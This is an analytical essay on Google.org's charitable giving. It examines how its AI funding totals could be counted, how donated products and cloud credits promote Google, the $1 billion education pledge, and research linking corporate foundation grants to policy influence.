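Older work can also be labelled as AI later. In October 2017, Goodwill, a US nonprofit that helps people find jobs, launched a programme to teach digital skills to more than one million people over three years. Google.org paid for it with $10 million, at the time its largest grant to a single organisation, according to Google's *With Goodwill, we're helping more Americans learn digital skills*. The grant was part of the $1 billion pledge and did not involve AI.

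Google.org renewed its support in 2022. In *Connecting more Americans to in-demand digital skills*, Walker and Preston (2022) announced $7 million in grants and $7 million in donated search advertising, but did not describe this $14 million as AI funding either. By then Google.org had committed $17 million in cash to the programme, and Goodwill had placed more than 300,000 people in jobs.

In April 2024 Goodwill became one of the first recipients of the AI Opportunity Fund. It added an introductory AI course from Google to an existing programme and set out to teach AI skills to 200,000 people, according to Goodwill. Porat did not disclose the size of the new grant. A narrow count of AI funding would include only that grant, while a broad one would add the earlier $17 million. It would be careless to count the $7 million in advertising as well.

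The results of AI giving are even harder to separate from the rest than the money is. When Porat launched the fund, she wrote that 400,000 Americans had found jobs after training with Goodwill since 2017. They all found those jobs before the fund existed. The *Impact Report 2025* gives almost the same figure, "more than 400,000 people", under "Impact" in its account of the AI Opportunity Fund. A reader could easily credit the fund with seven years of results from ordinary digital training.

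A larger programme in Europe could also be reclassified as AI funding. Google.org has spent more than $150 million on digital skills there over five years, working with 70 organisations. *Google.org Future of Work* (Ateh, 2026) presents the results as lessons for "the AI era" but does not call the grants AI funding. If Google.org began to count them that way, its $265 million AI total would rise by more than half without any new money.

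## Where does the giving end and promotion begin?

Most of what Google.org reports giving also promotes Google's products. Donated products make up $18 billion of its roughly $24 billion in reported support, though the share would probably be much smaller if Google valued them at cost. Some cash grants come with Google courses or cloud credits, some go to think tanks that study questions in which Google has a stake, and some have no obvious link to its business.

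Three tests help to tell these cases apart:

- **Product:** Does the grant require or favour a Google product?
- **Demand:** Does it build demand or goodwill that Google would otherwise have to pay for?
- **Policy:** Does it fund people who shape policy towards Google?

| Gift | Product | Demand | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad Grants | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Workspace with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
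| Training with Google's AI Essentials course | Yes | Probably | Rarely |
| Accelerators with Google Cloud credits | Yes | Probably | Rarely |
| Digital Futures grants to think tanks | No | Some goodwill | Yes |
| Cash for GiveDirectly's early work | No | A little goodwill | No |

A gift that benefits Google can still help the recipient. Free advertising, for example, can help a food bank find donors. But because the company gets something back, the gift's dollar value overstates what Google gave up.

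### Products, courses and cloud credits

Nonprofits that use Ad Grants learn to run campaigns in Google's system, and some may later pay for more than the free allowance. In 2024, Google gave Ad Grants users access to Performance Max, an AI feature that finds relevant searches and helps write ads. Paying advertisers use it too. Nonprofits that use Workspace also have a reason to stay with Google, because moving years of email and documents elsewhere is a nuisance.

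Google.org's staff once distanced themselves from Google's free advertising and office software. Boss noted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that both build brand loyalty, and Jacquelline Fuller told her that Google's leaders "don't want sham philanthropy". The *Impact Report 2025* now presents the free advertising and software as part of Google.org's approach.

Training grants are harder to classify. The $3.5 million grant gives veterans free access to Google's AI Essentials course and cybersecurity certificate. That favours Google, but someone who learns to check a chatbot's answers can use the skill with a rival's chatbot. It would help to know whether a nonprofit could spend its grant on another company's course, but Google.org doesn't say in its description of the grant.

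The accelerators provide both cash and credits for Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. When the credits run out, a nonprofit that built its software there may have to pay Google or rebuild the software elsewhere. The cash may not tie the nonprofit to Google in this way.

### The $1 billion for US higher education

In an August 2025 Google post, Sundar Pichai promised "$1 billion in funding over three years" for American education. He said the money would cover AI literacy programmes, research funding and cloud computing, among other things. The post also introduced a Gemini study mode and offered college students a free year of Google AI Pro, a paid plan that includes a more capable version of Gemini.

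Cai reported for Reuters, in *Google commits US$1bn for AI training at US universities*, that the US$1bn also includes the value of paid AI tools that Google gives students for free, so the same figure covers both the gift and the product launch. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, declined to say how much was cash for outside institutions and how much would cover bills for Google's own cloud services and subscriptions.

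The free AI Pro subscriptions could account for much of the $1 billion. AI Pro cost about $20 a month in the United States at the time, or $240 a year. If Google counts each free plan at that price, about 4.2 million sign-ups, in a country with roughly 19 million college students, would account for the whole $1 billion without any cash leaving the company. Google's actual split could be very different, but without that breakdown, none of the $1 billion belongs in a total for cash giving.

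A free year is also a common way to sell subscriptions. The British version of the offer, in Google's *Bringing the best of AI to university students, free of charge*, includes the words "subscription required thereafter". Cai pointed out that technology companies stand to win business when students who know their products start work. Microsoft had pledged $4 billion for AI in education a month earlier, so Google had a competitive reason to make a similar offer, apart from philanthropy.

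Google also promoted the commitment in Washington. A month after the announcement, Pichai spoke to cabinet officials at an event where Google highlighted the $1 billion and its offer of Gemini to every American high school (Pichai, 2025, *CEO Sundar Pichai's remarks at the White House AI Education Taskforce*).

### The turn from grants to engineering

The argument over self-interest goes back to Google.org's early years. When Larry Brilliant set its first priorities, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the effort "should not just be more money" and should draw on something unusual that Google had. Google.org still relied heavily on grants and investments.

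That changed in February 2009, when Brilliant stepped aside and wrote on the company blog that Google.org had achieved most when it used "Google's strengths in technology and information" (Google, 2009). His examples included Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches, and PowerMeter, which let people track their electricity use at home. Megan Smith took over while keeping her job as vice president for new business development. Helft reported in *Google Chief for Charity Steps Down on Revamp* that Google.org might cut its funding for nonprofits that were not closely aligned with Google projects.

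Smith argued that Google had almost 10,000 engineers, and that grants that didn't use their talents gave them nothing to do. She told Boss that teams had to justify projects by their social benefit, not their commercial value. But reviewers also asked one team, "Why is this something only Google could do?" That question favours projects that depend on Google's data or computers, which makes a "yes" on the product test much more likely.

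Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, objected, telling Helft that the company's "habits and ideology", rather than the needs of communities, would lead the philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debating Google.org's Revamp* (2009) collected other reactions. Anya Kamenetz, a writer at Fast Company, wondered whether the change was a "cutback in disguise" that let Google polish its image and build its business while spending less. Nathaniel Whittemore, a blogger at Change.org, welcomed the change because Google's technical skills were real and valuable, but said people should call out any projects that became self-serving.

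By 2011 Google was comparing the new approach to "skills-based giving". *Can Google Change the World?*, a contributor's article in HuffPost, defended it by arguing that many large problems result from millions of individual choices, such as how people use energy, so better information can do more than grants. The approach works better where people lack information than where they know what they need but can't afford it.

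In Nonprofit Quarterly, Cohen (2011) criticised Google.org for earlier grants of $11 million to InSTEDD, which Brilliant had founded, and $2.5 million to the Seva Foundation, which he had co-founded. Google and Brilliant both had explanations for them. The three tests would not flag either case, because they cover only benefits to the company, not personal ties.

The suspicion returned in October 2018, when Google.org launched the AI Impact Challenge. Earlier that year, Google employees had quit over a Pentagon contract involving drones. Detrick wrote in *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (2018) that the challenge followed a series of attempts to clean up the company's reputation in AI. SiliconANGLE wrote in *Google to fund AI 'social good' projects with $25M in grants* (2018) that people might see the challenge as a public-relations move, but Jeff Dean, Google's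 head of AI, said the initiative and the criticism were "not really related". The timing is weak evidence for the critics' view, because Microsoft already had a similar programme and Google might have wanted one anyway.

### Does Google help most where its skills lie?

Fuller, who came to Google.org from the Gates Foundation, gave the standard reply to these criticisms. She told Cheney (2017), in *Q&A with the head of Google.org*, that good philanthropy starts with an analysis of the donor's "unique skills, assets and resources". Her argument has some merit. Google.org Fellows helped Seattle build CiviForm, a website where residents can apply for several public services in one place. The software is open-source, so other governments can use and adapt it freely, and an outside organisation now maintains the code.

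CiviForm used Google's skills without tying cities to a Google product. Those skills are a good reason for Google to lend engineers, but a much weaker reason to give cloud credits that work only at Google. A nonprofit with unrestricted cash can buy a Google product if it is the best choice.

The projects from the 2009 turn had mixed results. Google closed PowerMeter in 2011. Flu Trends badly overestimated flu in the 2012–13 season, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Earth Engine, which analyses satellite images to track deforestation and other changes, became a widely used research tool. It is probably the best case for the skills argument, because only Google or a few other companies could have built it, but Google has also sold it to businesses since 2022.

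GiveDirectly's early work, by contrast, needed very little from Google except money. It gives cash to people in poverty with no conditions attached. Fuller told Cheney that she was sceptical until she saw randomised trials, which compare people chosen by chance to receive the money with similar people who got none. The trials found less hunger and more new businesses, among other benefits. In Kenya the money went out through M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that Google does not own. Fuller had joined GiveDirectly's board by 2017, so she had a personal tie to it, but the grant did not promote a product.

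Unlike the earlier work, a later grant to GiveDirectly demonstrates a Google technology. In Nigeria's Kogi State, the charity enrolled 30,000 people and used Google's flood forecasts to pay the households most at risk before the water peaked. The forecasts are free and public, and the early payments may well have helped. GiveDirectly could find out what Google's skills added by comparing these payments with ones timed by the best alternative forecast.

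### A third of the time at half the cost?

In the *Impact Report 2025*, organisations funded by Google.org report that, on average, AI cuts the time they need to reach their goals by over two thirds and their costs by half. This seems to support the skills argument.

The grantees reported this themselves, to their funder. Google.org doesn't say how many answered, how the question was worded or what comparison they made. Each one most likely estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Such estimates tend to make AI look better than it is, because grantees may want more funding and because Google.org chose many of them for projects that suited AI.

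It is also hard to tell how much of the figure comes from AI and how much from free labour. Organisations that hosted Google.org Fellows reported reaching their goals on those projects more than 60% faster, which is nearly the same saving. And if grantees counted only their own spending, they left out the cost of the free help, so a project could halve a charity's own costs and still cost more overall. Wadhwani AI's nine Fellows, for example, put in roughly 9,400 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $940,000 on top of its $2 million grant.

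An independent test would start with a pool of suitable applicants larger than Google.org could fund. Outside evaluators would randomly assign some to receive the AI package and others to receive unrestricted cash of equal value. They would set the goals in advance, count donated staff time and computing at market prices, and include failed projects. This would be expensive for small grants but reasonable for a $30 million programme. Google.org already cites a simpler comparison for its internet safety lessons, in which British children who took part were twice as likely to improve their understanding as children who did not.

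### Grants to people who shape policy

The Digital Futures grants do not require a Google product, but they pay for research on decisions that affect Google, such as how to meet AI's demand for energy. Johnson described the recipients as "independent thinkers" and said the first group had studied how to build "innovation-friendly guardrails". The 2026 recipients include American Compass, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Urban Institute, all of which work on public policy in the United States.

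Research on other companies gives some reason for concern. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied 324 foundations of large US companies from 1998 to 2014. It found that a foundation gave more to charities in a House member's district when the company's lobbying and the member's committees had more issues in common. The study followed each pair of company and member over time, which rules out explanations such as a company always giving more near its headquarters.

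Donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which give money to candidates, followed the same pattern much more strongly. A 1% rise in shared issues went with about 0.04% more charitable giving and 0.64% more PAC money. If PAC money is entirely political, and a committee seat affects the benefit from both kinds of giving equally, the ratio of the two responses implies that 6.3% of charitable giving is political. The estimate doubles to 12.6% if a committee seat instead raises the benefit from PAC money twice as much as the benefit from charitable giving.

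Bertrand and colleagues also found that a nonprofit was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation grant if a politician sat on its board, after accounting for the nonprofit's state, size and sector. Well-connected nonprofits may be better at raising money in general, so this result is weaker evidence by itself. But foundations were more likely to give to such a nonprofit when the politician sat on committees that the foundation's company lobbied.

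Think tank grants are closer to what *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied. The paper matched public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations. In the year after a grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Its comments also resembled the donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a recent grantee had commented, regulators' discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor company's comments.

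Companies may be buying these comments, or they may be funding nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to take part. Bertrand and colleagues think the closer match in wording just after a grant makes the second explanation less plausible, though they do not rule it out. Even if it is correct, regulators who don't know about the money may mistake a funded ally for an independent voice.

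Neither study establishes a motive for any Google.org grant. Both describe averages across many companies, and both leave out direct company giving because the researchers could not trace it. Most of Google.org's giving is direct. Digital Futures is more open than the grants in *Hall of Mirrors*, since Google announces the programme and names some recipients. But in its 2026 announcement, Google named only four recipients and did not say how much each would get. With a full list of grant dates and amounts, researchers could check whether think tanks' positions on data centres or AI regulation moved closer to Google's after a grant than those of similar think tanks that received nothing.
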